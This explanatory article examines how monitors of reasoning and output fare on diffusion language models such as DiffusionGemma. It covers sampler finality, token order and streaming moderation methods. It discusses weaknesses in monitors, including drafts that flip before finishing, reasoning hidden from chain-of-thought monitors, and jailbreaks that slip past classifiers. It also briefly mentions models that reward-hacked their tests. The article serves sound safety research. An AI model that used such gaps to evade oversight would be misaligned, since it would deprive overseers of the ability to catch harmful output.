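# Monitoring the reasoning and outputs of diffusion language models

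## How do diffusion language models write, and what do ordinary monitors rely on?

A diffusion language model produces text by starting from a block of masked or random words and revising the whole block over several passes. Most chatbots instead run on autoregressive models, which write from left to right, one piece at a time, and never change a piece once it is written. A monitor is a person, model or classifier that reads a model's text or internal state to detect errors or misconduct. Examples include a filter that cuts off harmful answers and a second model that checks the first model's reasoning for signs of deceit. Developers designed most existing monitors for autoregressive models, so whether one works on a diffusion model depends on which features of left-to-right writing it uses.

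### Writing from left to right

Both kinds of model handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model takes the tokens written so far and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. In mathematical terms, the model splits the probability of a text x of L tokens into a product with one factor per token:

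p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to L

Each factor depends only on the tokens to the left of position i. Monitors use three properties that follow from this procedure.

When a language model writes by appending tokens, no later step replaces a token it has already added. A filter that has read the first hundred tokens has therefore read the first hundred tokens of the finished answer, although later text may change how they look in context.

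In an autoregressive model, later text cannot affect earlier text. If the model states its answer first and gives its reasons below, the written reasons had no part in producing the answer. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 4, an autoregressive model from Google, was asked to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to put the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, then correctly worked out −25, and had to append a correction because it could not change the −1 it had already written.

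A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes every token through a fixed stack of layers. Computation at a later position can use what the lower layers produced at earlier positions, but the top layer's result returns to the bottom of the stack only as the token that the software drew. Reasoning with more successive steps than the stack has room for must therefore pass through the text the model writes.

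### Chain-of-thought monitoring

The last of these properties is the main reason safety researchers value the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in words before or alongside its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads this reasoning and flags suspicious or harmful interactions. The operator can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

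They give two reasons to expect chain-of-thought monitoring to work. First, on hard tasks a transformer needs the written text as working memory, so some of the reasoning has to appear there, and training on human language makes it likely that people can read it. Second, many models write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to. This habit helps a monitor, but further training might weaken it. Developers who train a reasoning model also often reward only the final answer and leave the wording of the chain of thought alone, so the chain may contain an intention that the training would have penalised in the answer. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. However, a chain of thought is an incomplete record of the computation, and harmful reasoning can take place in a model's internal activations while the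 text looks innocent.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that new architectures could remove the advantage, such as models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Text diffusion is a different design, but it raises a related worry. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that a diffusion model can change its prediction for a token during generation, and let later tokens influence earlier ones, without leaving any trace of this in the finished text.

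### Writing by diffusion

The idea behind diffusion language models comes from image generation, where a model learns to turn noise into a picture. Developers define a procedure that gradually corrupts a clean text, then train a model to reverse it.

The ruining runs along a time t, from 0 (clean text) to 1 (pure noise). At time t each token in the block survives with probability κₜ, a number that falls from 1 to 0 as t rises, and otherwise noise takes its place. The procedure treats every position independently. Masked diffusion uses a blank symbol as the noise, so that at t = 1 the block consists of nothing but blanks. LLaDA and Dream, two openly released models that appear often in monitoring research, belong to this type. Random-token diffusion, which DiffusionGemma uses, puts in a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. If V is the size of the vocabulary, the probability of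 finding token v at a given position at time t is

κₜ · δ(v, original) + (1 − κₜ) / V

where δ equals 1 if v is the original token and 0 otherwise. For masked diffusion, the whole remainder 1 − κₜ goes to the blank symbol.

Training applies this procedure to ordinary text. The DiffusionGemma team picked a noise level t at random, replaced each token in a block of 256 with probability t, and trained the model to assign a high probability to the original token at every position. At t = 0.5, about half of the tokens are wrong. A blank shows where a token is missing, but nothing marks a random token as noise, so the model has to infer from the rest of the block whether each token belongs.

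To write, the software runs the process backwards. DiffusionGemma begins with a block of 256 random tokens. In each pass, called a denoising step, the model reads the prompt and the whole block and computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position. The software draws a candidate token at every position, keeps those where the model's prediction is nearly certain (the next section describes the rule), and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else. The next pass starts from this new block, along with a vector for each position that carries over the model's probabilities. The software allows up to 48 passes and uses about 12 on average.

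A masked model goes through the same loop with blanks instead of random tokens. It predicts all the missing tokens at once, and the software fills in some and leaves the rest blank for the next pass. In the basic method a filled position stays filled, although some versions can blank out a doubtful token again. DiffusionGemma's designers chose random tokens so that the model could revise its text by changing any token to any other, even one accepted in an earlier pass.

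All this requires bidirectional attention. Attention lets a transformer draw on other positions when it computes at one position. Autoregressive models restrict it to positions on the left. DiffusionGemma lifts that restriction inside the block, so position 3 can draw on position 200 as easily as on position 2. On the sum that Gemma 4 got wrong at first, DiffusionGemma's early passes also put a high probability on −1. The prediction moved to −15 at the next step and to −25 in later steps, while the working took shape further along in the same block. After five steps, the finished text opened with the correct answer. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. The leading answer was 9 at the fourth step and 8, the correct answer, three steps later.

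When a diffusion language model draws many tokens in one pass, it draws each one independently, so neighbouring tokens may clash. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both fit, the model may produce "New Angeles". Later passes take both tokens as input and can correct the mismatch. This is partly why a draft may look odd or contain something that the finished text would not.

Blocks have a fixed length and most answers are longer than one block, so DiffusionGemma writes several in sequence. When it finishes a block, it rereads the block from left to right, stores the result alongside the prompt, and starts a new block of random tokens. It repeats this until it produces an end-of-turn marker. Finished blocks never change, and because the model encodes them from left to right, later blocks have no influence on earlier ones. Between blocks, DiffusionGemma therefore behaves like an autoregressive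 model with very large tokens, and a monitor that reads only completed blocks still has a prefix that is fixed. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers, its outputs averaged about 4,000 tokens, or roughly sixteen blocks, on the seven benchmarks that the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* uses for speed comparisons.

### A six-token example

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to combine two cleaning products, and the finished answer is "Never mix bleach with ammonia.", which is six tokens counting the full stop. The table shows an invented run of four passes for each way of writing. Boxes are blanks, and italics mark random tokens.

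| Passes done | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Random-token diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | *lamp seven oddly Rome kettle of* |
| 1 | Never | ▢ ▢ bleach ▢ ▢ . | *grey Tuesday* bleach *soup nine* . |
| 2 | Never mix | ▢ mix bleach ▢ ammonia . | *harbour* mix bleach *seldom* ammonia . |
| 3 | Never mix bleach | ▢ mix bleach with ammonia . | Always mix bleach with ammonia . |
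| 4 | Never mix bleach with | Never mix bleach with ammonia . | Never mix bleach with ammonia . |

After one pass, a monitor of the autoregressive model reads "Never", which reveals little about the subject but will definitely be the first word of the answer. A monitor of either diffusion model reads "bleach" and a full stop, which reveal the topic and the length of the sentence but nothing about the advice.

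After two passes, the diffusion drafts contain both chemicals and the verb, so a filter that looks for dangerous combinations of words might already raise an alarm. In the random-token draft, the filter would also have to handle "harbour" and "seldom", which are real words but appear only as noise. "Seldom" also affects the draft's meaning.

The two diffusion methods differ at the third pass. The masked draft lacks only its first word, which determines whether the sentence is a warning or an instruction to make a toxic gas. The random-token draft is already a complete, grammatical and dangerous sentence. A monitor that treated it as a final prefix would stop the model one pass before the text became a safety warning. Conversely, if the draft had read "Never" and the last pass had changed it to "Always", a monitor that approved the draft would have let the dangerous version through.

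The words in the block are also only part of a draft. After the second pass, the model might have given "Always" a probability of 0.5 and "Never" 0.4 at the first position, even though the block shows "harbour" there. A monitor would need the probabilities to find the two candidates.

DiffusionGemma settles about 20 tokens per pass on average, and at its reported speed it finishes a whole block in about a sixth of a second. Most readers would never see the intermediate drafts unless someone recorded them.

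### The existing models, their speed and their quality

Research on reasoning in diffusion language models goes back at least to 2024, when Ye, Gong and colleagues trained small diffusion models to refine their reasoning steps in parallel (*Diffusion of Thought*). One with 424 million parameters solved 53.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 44.8% for a larger GPT-2 model that wrote its reasoning from left to right.

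Companies took an interest in diffusion language models because of their speed. In February 2025 or soon after, the start-up Inception showed Mercury Coder, a model for programming. According to *Text Generation by Diffusion*, its smaller version reached 1,109 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 207 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, an autoregressive coding model. Both versions of Mercury Coder scored lower than another autoregressive model, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, on all six coding benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 and put its speed at 1,479 tokens per second, with benchmark results roughly level with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

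*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's open successor on 10 June 2026. The model has 25.2 billion parameters and activates 3.8 billion of them for each token. Its designers retrained the finished Gemma 4 26B A4B in two stages, using less than 10% of the tokens that had gone into the original. The first stage taught the model to restore noisy blocks. The second combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with training to reach them in fewer passes. This second stage raised the average score on two benchmarks by 10 points and the number of tokens produced per pass from 5 to nearly 20. It also nearly halved the length of the outputs, so there is less written reasoning for a monitor to read.

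When a graphics processor serves a single user, an autoregressive model spends most of its time moving parameters out of memory, once for every token. DiffusionGemma is faster because it handles 256 positions per transfer, and its pass takes only 3.2 times as long as the Gemma 4 pass that yields one token. The advantage shrinks as users are added, and from about 32 simultaneous requests onward the autoregressive model has the higher total output. Google concedes that DiffusionGemma can raise costs in busy cloud services.

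The following figures come from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and AIME tests competition mathematics. Scores are percentages.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2026 | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 73.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, run from left to right | 79.8 | 71.4 | 84.2 | 204 |
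| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 82.3 | 77.1 | 88.3 | 303 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash (100B) | 68.7 | 39.4 | 80.0 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion (14B) | 47.0 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 49 |
| Mercury 2 (high effort) | 75.2 | 79.4 | 91.7 | 600 |

The speeds are only roughly comparable. The team ran LLaDA on eight newer processors, Nemotron at a higher numerical precision, and Mercury 2 through a public interface. Gemma 4 used a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. DiffusionGemma and Gemini Diffusion share the figure of 1,479, apparently by coincidence, since the measurements are separate. Google's own chart at the June launch listed DiffusionGemma at 1,107.

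DiffusionGemma can also write autoregressively with the same parameters (second row of the table). When it does, it closes most of the gap to Gemma 4 on the science and mathematics questions, which suggests that the loss there comes more from writing by diffusion than from the retraining. The comparison is imperfect because the autoregressive outputs were also about 30% longer, but a model that can write both ways is still a useful control for research on monitoring.

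Inception has released new models quickly. The company said Mercury 2, released in February 2026, generates 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. The table's figure of 600 is an outside estimate by Google's team. In September 2026, Ermon claimed in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that the new model generates 1,107 tokens per second and is comparable in quality to low-cost models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Mercury 3 followed in October. Inception says it is four to eight times faster than GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash and beats all three on tests of autonomous tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce*. DonanımHaber's *Inception, GPT-6 Luna'dan 8 kat daha hızlı olduğunu iddia ettiği Mercury 3'ü*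 reports that the model is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and has not yet been independently tested.

Inception and Google have not released the parameters of Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, the diffusion models with the strongest claimed results, so outside researchers can record internal activations only in open models such as DiffusionGemma, LLaDA and Dream. Most of what they can learn about monitoring activations therefore concerns these open models.

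## When does a token become final?

The sampler, the software that turns a diffusion model's probabilities into the next draft, determines whether a token can still change in later drafts. The same model can run with different samplers, so a monitor that works with one may fail with another.

*RES* (Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues, 2026) separates two choices that a sampler makes for every position after every denoising step. One is which token to put there: the sampler can accept the model's new prediction, keep the current token, or insert fresh noise. The other is whether to move the position out of the block and into the stored context, after which its token can't change. Accepting a prediction therefore puts it in the current draft but doesn't necessarily make it final. It may become final immediately, some steps later, or only when the block ends.

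### Masked samplers

The simplest masked sampler fills blanks at random. When it moves from noise level t to a lower level s, it fills each blank with probability

(κₛ − κₜ) / (1 − κₜ)

where κ is the survival probability from the corruption procedure. If κ rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, the four probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so each pass fills about a quarter of the block. Confidence-based samplers instead fill the blanks where the model is surest of its prediction. Both kinds act only on blanks, so acceptance and finality coincide. This suits a monitor, but it also means that the model can't repair an early mistake.

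Some masked samplers re-mask doubtful tokens, so a filled position can change until the block ends. A monitor can at least see this happen, because the position goes blank again. Pynadath and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned masked models to revise tokens already revealed.

### DiffusionGemma's entropy-bounded rule

DiffusionGemma's sampler uses a rule that Ben-Hamu and colleagues devised for masked models. It ranks positions by entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about a token:

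H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary

If the model gives one token a probability of 98% and another 2%, the entropy is about 0.10. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69.

The sampler sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts the largest set S for which

Σ Hᵢ − max Hᵢ ≤ 0.1, with both terms taken over S

Suppose a block had only five positions, with entropies 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90.

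| Positions in the set | Sum of entropies | Largest entropy | Difference | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | yes |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | yes |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 | yes |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.29 | no |

The sampler accepts the first four positions and puts a random token in the fifth.

The limit exists because the sampler draws all the tokens of a pass independently, which can produce mismatches like "New Angeles". According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), the entropy budget limits how much the accepted tokens can depend on one another, so drawing them separately does little harm. Tokens can clash only if at least two positions are undecided, so the rule leaves out the largest entropy, which allows one undecided position among near-certain ones.

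As a result, acceptance is weaker evidence of certainty than it may seem. In the example, the sampler accepts the fourth position even though its entropy of 0.20 is twice the limit. Without that position, the sampler would accept the one with an entropy of 0.90, since 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. An entropy of 0.90 could correspond to three candidates with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The sampler accepts at least one token in every pass, however high its entropy, because a set with one member always has a difference of zero.

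The sampler also sharpens the probabilities before it computes the entropies, and it sharpens them more with each pass. It does this by dividing the model's raw scores by a temperature that falls from 0.8 in the first pass towards 0.4 in the 48th. Two candidates with probabilities of 90% and 10% before sharpening have an entropy of about 0.23 at a temperature of 0.8 and about 0.03 at 0.4. The sampler can therefore reject a token in an early pass and accept it in a later one, even if the model's raw scores are the same. A typical block ends after about 12 passes, when the temperature is still around 0.7.

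A token accepted in one pass can be replaced in the next because, as Engels and colleagues note, the sampler works out the accepted set from scratch each time. DiffusionGemma's sampler fills every position with either a newly drawn prediction or a random token on every pass, so a word stays in the draft only as long as the model keeps predicting it and the sampler keeps accepting it. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* illustrates this with Sudoku, where the sampler replaces a digit with a random one if the model's confidence in it drops. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* says that accepted tokens remain open to revision until the block is finished, so the launch announcement by O'Donoghue and Flennerhag is too strong in describing the model as "locking in" correct tokens.

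The block ends when the model's predictions have settled or after 48 passes. The software then outputs the most probable token at every position. Earlier drafts contain randomly drawn tokens, so even the last draft can differ from the finished text.

### The order in which tokens appear

If DiffusionGemma filled its blocks from left to right, a monitor of drafts could read the beginning of each block early. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured how closely the model follows this order. They attached a recorder to the sampler's token-accepting function and noted the first call that accepted each position. Their main run used 20 prompts for each of six task types, with five random seeds per prompt, for a total of 600 generations.

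The paper describes DiffusionGemma as a masked model, but Google's account, that it uses random tokens instead, is the more reliable one. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which builds on the same model, also states that the model has no mask state. This discrepancy doesn't affect the measurements, because the recorder logs which positions the sampler accepted, not what it put in the others.

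Asaria and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order in which tokens were accepted with their order in the text. It checks, for every pair of tokens, whether the one further left was accepted earlier. A value of 1 means tokens were accepted strictly left to right, 0 means no relation between the two orders, and −1 means tokens were accepted right to left. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

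| Task | Correlation with text position | Tokens first accepted per call | Pairs accepted in the same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 (0.46 to 0.57) | 25.5 | 28% |
| Code completion (HumanEval) | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.53) | 23.0 | 49% |
| Code synthesis (MBPP) | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.65) | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 (0.42 to 0.50) | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) | 12.6 | 11% |
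| JSON | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.00) | 8.5 | 72% |

On most tasks, DiffusionGemma tends to generate text from left to right, though not in strict order. It accepts about 13 to 26 new content tokens per call on mathematics, code and open-ended instructions, and fewer on the two tasks with short outputs. For JSON, a token's position in the text barely predicts when it appears.

For comparison, Asaria and colleagues calculated the correlation for a hypothetical sampler that accepts 16 tokens at a time from left to right. It was between 0.94 and 0.96 on mathematics, open-ended instructions and both kinds of code, far above the measured values. On short factual answers it was only 0.41, slightly below DiffusionGemma's. Those answers are about 20 tokens long, so most of their tokens fall into the first group of 16 and count as ties. DiffusionGemma's low correlation on these answers therefore can't show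 that it departs from left-to-right order.

The correlation also depends on how many tokens are grouped together. When Asaria and colleagues divided the mathematics answers into stretches of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, it rose steadily with length, from 0.59 to 0.91. The calculation dates each stretch by its earliest accepted token, so it shows that the stretches begin in order but not when they are complete. The result therefore doesn't establish that a monitor can read 64-token stretches one after another.

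Several traps can distort measurements of this kind:

- **Padding.** DiffusionGemma fills the unused end of a block with end-of-sequence tokens, and the sampler accepts these first. If a researcher counts them, the correlation drops to about −0.9 and the model appears to write backwards. Engels and colleagues saw where this comes from. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model was nearly certain after a single pass that every position beyond the 55th would be padding, and the answer came to 50 tokens.
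- **Ties.** Tokens accepted in the same call have no order among themselves. In the JSON outputs this applies to 72% of all pairs, so the correlation there rests on the remaining 28%.
- **Pooling.** Asaria and colleagues also tested whether low entropy at acceptance predicts a correct answer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.75 on mathematics and 0.47 on factual questions. When they pooled the tasks it fell to 0.44, as if confidence were a sign of error, because the tasks differ in both their accuracy and their usual entropy.
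- **Reversals.** The recorder notes the first acceptance, and the sampler may later reject the same position. Among the generations without any reversal, the correlations were similar (0.58 on mathematics and 0.39 on code completion), so reversals do not explain the partial order.

Asaria and colleagues also report that tokens had an average entropy of 0.002 to 0.012 when first accepted, and conclude that the sampler accepts tokens well inside its limit of 0.1. That comparison is misleading because the limit applies to a sum of entropies, not an average. If the sampler accepts 26 positions at once, 25 of them count towards the limit, so their average entropy can be at most 0.004.

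Averages can also hide the order in which particular kinds of text form. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a Python function that finds the longest contiguous run in a list of integers. The model first settled the function's name and the markers around the code, then the main loop, and only then the variables and comments above the loop. They saw this skeleton-first order in many coding prompts, and it fits the moderate correlations for code in the table. A monitor reading early drafts of a program may therefore see an operation before its target, such as a loop that deletes files before the line that names the folder.

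A task's logic also seems to influence the order in which tokens settle. An informal experiment compared graduate-level science questions, poems and a puzzle that required the model to reason in reverse. Tokens settled roughly in the order of each task's logic, but those further left also tended to settle earlier. This tendency may come from Gemma 4, the autoregressive model on which DiffusionGemma is based. On easy problems, the answer sometimes settled before the written reasoning.

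### How often accepted tokens change

With the default limit of 0.1, Pynadath and colleagues found that 97% to 99% of accepted positions never change afterwards. In a full block of 256 tokens, the remaining 1% to 3% would be about three to eight tokens. Asaria and colleagues instead counted how often the sampler rejected a position it had previously accepted. There were 4,524 such reversals in the 600 generations, or 7.5 per generation on average. The median was only 2, and 220 generations had none, so a minority of outputs accounts for most of the reversals.

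At these rates, most of an accepted draft will survive. But which tokens change matters for monitoring, because changing "Always" to "Never" can reverse the meaning of a draft even when 99% of its tokens are final. The overall rates don't measure how often changes fall on such words rather than on commas and articles.

The rates also depend on the entropy limit, which operators can change. Raising it lets the sampler accept more tokens per pass, which makes the model faster but less accurate. Pynadath and colleagues found that accepted tokens also changed much more often at higher limits. To see whether these changes were useful, they compared the normal version with one that froze each token on acceptance, using two coding tests and a set of graduate-level science questions. As they raised the limit, the frozen version's score fell from 73% to about 20%, while the normal version's stayed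 near 70%. At high limits, the model evidently relies on correcting tokens it has already accepted. If a monitor has been tested only at the default limit, the drafts it reads may therefore become far less stable when an operator tunes the model for speed.

The model revises these predictions because the rest of the block has changed, not because of random tokens. When Pynadath and colleagues switched off the random tokens, so that rejected positions kept their current tokens, accepted tokens changed about as often as before.

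A model that can revise a token won't necessarily do so. Engels and colleagues saw cases in which DiffusionGemma kept an early wrong answer, often because the correct one had a different length and would have shifted all the following tokens. A token may therefore stay the same for several passes only because it is hard to change.

### What a monitor can treat as final

In DiffusionGemma, a finished block is always final. Inside a block, it depends on the sampler:

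| Sampler | When a token can no longer change |
|---|---|
| Masked, without re-masking | as soon as the sampler fills the position |
| Masked, with re-masking | when the block ends |
| DiffusionGemma's default | when the block ends |
| Rolling Entropy Sampler | when the sampler stores the stretch that contains it |

Even if a masked sampler never re-masks, the tokens that are final partway through sampling are scattered over the block, and the decisive word may be filled in last, as in the bleach example.

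The Rolling Entropy Sampler, which Pynadath and colleagues built for DiffusionGemma, comes closest to restoring a final prefix. Once it has accepted an unbroken run of tokens of some minimum length, such as 32, at the start of the block, it stores that run permanently and adds the same number of new random positions at the far end. Tokens after the run can still be revised. They designed it for speed, because the default sampler keeps recomputing text that has already settled. By the 20th pass, on average, more than half of the block belongs to an opening stretch that has reached its final wording. However, they could identify that stretch only in retrospect, so the rolling sampler relies on acceptance, the best available sign during generation that a token has settled.

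The method needs no retraining and raised the number of tokens per pass from 19.3 to 25.5 on seven benchmarks, while average accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.8%. Most of the loss came from an instruction-following test, where the score fell from 93.1% to 82.4%. An operator could accept the lower accuracy to give a monitor final text in smaller portions, although nobody has yet shown that this improves monitoring.

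With the default sampler, tokens become final one whole block at a time, and a block holds up to 256 tokens. Many replies fit in a single block. DiffusionGemma's answers without written reasoning averaged 239 tokens on the same instruction-following test, so a monitor would have no final text to read until a typical answer was complete.

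## Can harmful output be stopped while it is being written?

Many chatbot services run a separate classifier on the model's output to catch harmful answers that safety training didn't prevent. If the classifier checks only complete answers, users must either wait for the check or risk reading harmful text before the service withdraws it. Streaming moderation avoids this by checking each token as the model writes it and stopping generation as soon as the text looks harmful. This suits autoregressive models because tokens that have been checked can't change. A diffusion model may still change the tokens in a block until the block is finished, so a monitor must either wait until then or find a reliable warning sign in the drafts.

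### Streaming moderation of autoregressive models

A streaming monitor makes one decision per token. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, write this as

(rₜ, aₜ) = f(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

where x is the user's request, yₜ is the newest token and the tokens before it form the prefix. The judgement rₜ is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the action aₜ is either "continue" or "block". In the basic version, one unsafe judgement ends the answer.

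Developers can build a crude streaming monitor by taking a classifier trained on complete answers and running it on the unfinished answer after every token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with classifiers based on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Their 7-billion-parameter classifier, which had been trained only on complete answers, let through 93% of harmless answers when judging complete text but only 63% when judging unfinished text.

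Training a monitor for unfinished text requires labels for individual words. FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers, provides them. A language model judged whether each sentence was harmful, and a simple rule then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every harmful sentence as harmful. About a third of the words in harmful answers have this label, and they are spread roughly evenly over the text, so a monitor can't succeed by memorising where they tend to occur.

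Their Streaming Content Monitor learns from these word labels and from a verdict on the whole answer. An additional training term enforces a logical rule: if the answer as a whole is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful too. If h is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful and m is the highest score of any token, the rule holds with probability

1 − h + h · m

When the overall score h is 0.9 and the token score m is 0.1, this value is only 0.19, so training pushes the model to raise m or lower h. If m is 0.9 instead, the value is 0.91. This training teaches the token scorer something about how answers usually continue, although it reads only the prefix during use.

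Li, Sheng and colleagues use a monitor that halts the model once it has flagged k tokens, a number the operator sets. As they raised k, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A service for children might therefore choose a lower k than a customer helpline.

The 7-billion-parameter version of the monitor let 98% of harmless answers through and caught 97% of the harmful ones. On average it needed only the first 18% of an answer. These results come from a held-out tenth of FineHarm, which has the same sources and labelling rule as the training data, so accuracy on unfamiliar material may be lower.

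Wang and colleagues tested streaming monitors on harder material and found many more errors, which they attribute to the monitors judging text without seeing what comes next. A monitor may block an answer at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose", even if the answer goes on to discuss prevention. It may also pass a harmful answer whose individual words look harmless. Across four collections of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the small streaming monitor Qwen3Guard-Stream led to wrongful refusals 28.4% of the time.

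FreoStream adds a verifier that runs when the streaming monitor flags a token. The verifier writes a short forecast of the rest of the answer, reasons about the partial answer and forecast together, and gives its own verdict. Generation stops only if the monitor and the verifier both give a verdict of "unsafe". The rate of wrongful refusals was 7.2% with the verifier and 28.7% without it. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the forecast and how much from the second verdict, since removing the verifier removes both.

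The missing continuation is probably not the only cause of error. A related model of the same size, which judged the request together with the complete answer, still wrongly refused 17.1% of the harmless prompts. It also let through 30.3% of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training.

### What goes wrong inside a diffusion block

A diffusion draft contains a rough version of the text further along in the block, which FreoStream has to predict. In principle this could help a monitor, but streaming moderation relies on text staying the same after the monitor judges it.

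In the bleach example, a monitor could have blocked a draft that was about to become a safety warning, or approved one that was about to become dangerous. Most accepted tokens stay the same, but a monitor can't predict which will change, so it has to judge the whole block again after every pass. With 12 passes over 256 positions, it makes 3,072 token judgements per block instead of 256.

Drafts are also unlike anything in a streaming monitor's training data, because they contain blanks or random words. The Qwen2.5 classifier made far more errors when only the end of the text was missing, so gaps and noise throughout could well cause even more. Neither Li, Sheng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their monitors on diffusion drafts.

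Counting flags is also hard to adapt to diffusion models. Li, Sheng and colleagues chose their flag limit, k, from the range 1 to 10. DiffusionGemma often accepts more than ten new tokens in one pass, so a single provisional draft could exceed the limit.

### Judging blocks, judging drafts or waiting for a flag to persist

An operator can respond in three ways. The times in this table are for DiffusionGemma and leave out the monitor's own running time.

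| Repair | Earliest possible halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only finished blocks | 0.17 seconds | the model computes the whole harmful block first |
| Judge every draft | 0.014 seconds | flagged words may vanish, and approved drafts may turn harmful |
| Halt when a flag persists for three passes | 0.043 seconds | misses words that turn harmful in the last passes |

**Finished blocks.** According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model writes about 1,500 tokens per second for a single user on one Nvidia H100 processor. A block of 256 tokens therefore takes

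256 / 1,500 ≈ 0.17 seconds

If the service shows only finished blocks, the user already has to wait for each block to finish, so moderation adds only the classifier's running time. The user also sees no part of a harmful block, whereas a streaming monitor on an autoregressive model usually lets some harmful words through before it reacts.

The wait is also short by the standards of streaming moderation. A monitor that needs 18% of a 256-token answer has to wait for 46 tokens, which Gemma 4 writes in about 0.15 seconds at 303 tokens per second.

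At a constant speed, the delay grows in proportion to the block size, so a block of 1,024 tokens would take 0.68 seconds and one of 4,096 tokens would take 2.7 seconds. The delay also grows when the model slows down. On a busy server that gave each user only 100 tokens per second, a block of 256 tokens would take 2.6 seconds.

An ordinary classifier trained on complete answers works unchanged on replies that fit into one block. In longer answers, the monitor can't see the next block, so a phrase like "how to overdose" remains a problem mainly when it falls near the end of a block.

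Judging DiffusionGemma's drafts before a block is finished saves little computing time for the added risk of error. Each pass takes about 14 milliseconds, so if a monitor flags the third of twelve drafts, the operator saves nine passes, or about 0.13 seconds. Judging drafts is more useful when blocks are long, when the sampler fills only one token per pass, or when the operator wants to steer the model towards a safe answer instead of halting it.

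A rule that halts the model only after three flagged drafts in a row would ignore the "Always" that appears for only one pass in the bleach example. It would also miss the word if it first appeared in the last pass, so the operator would still need to check the finished block. The closest rule that has been tested is the k-token rule of Li, Sheng and colleagues, which counts flags on different tokens rather than repeated flags on the same one.

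For a model as fast as DiffusionGemma, checking finished blocks seems the best default, because operators can run existing classifiers on final text with little delay. The other two repairs work only if drafts contain a reliable sign of harm. Researchers have looked for such signs in masked diffusion models, mostly LLaDA and Dream.

### A2D: end-of-sequence as an alarm

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) train the model itself to flag harmful text. They mask random tokens in harmful answers and train the model to predict the end-of-sequence token at every masked position. This token normally marks the end of an answer or fills unused space after it. On safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, the model still learns to restore the original tokens. They use 30,000 training examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers.

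The number of masked tokens varies at random, so the model is trained on drafts that range from nearly empty to nearly complete. As a result, the probability of the end-of-sequence token rises whenever the request or the text written so far is harmful. A monitor can read this probability after every pass. It is high from the start if the request is openly harmful, but if the request is disguised, it may be low at first and rise as the answer becomes harmful.

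Ordinary safety training doesn't provide such a lasting signal. Jeung and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained LLaDA models with those of the base model without that training on 150 harmful prompts. The predictions differed greatly in the first few steps and then converged, whether the model filled its blanks from left to right, by confidence or at random. After A2D training, the difference remained large throughout.

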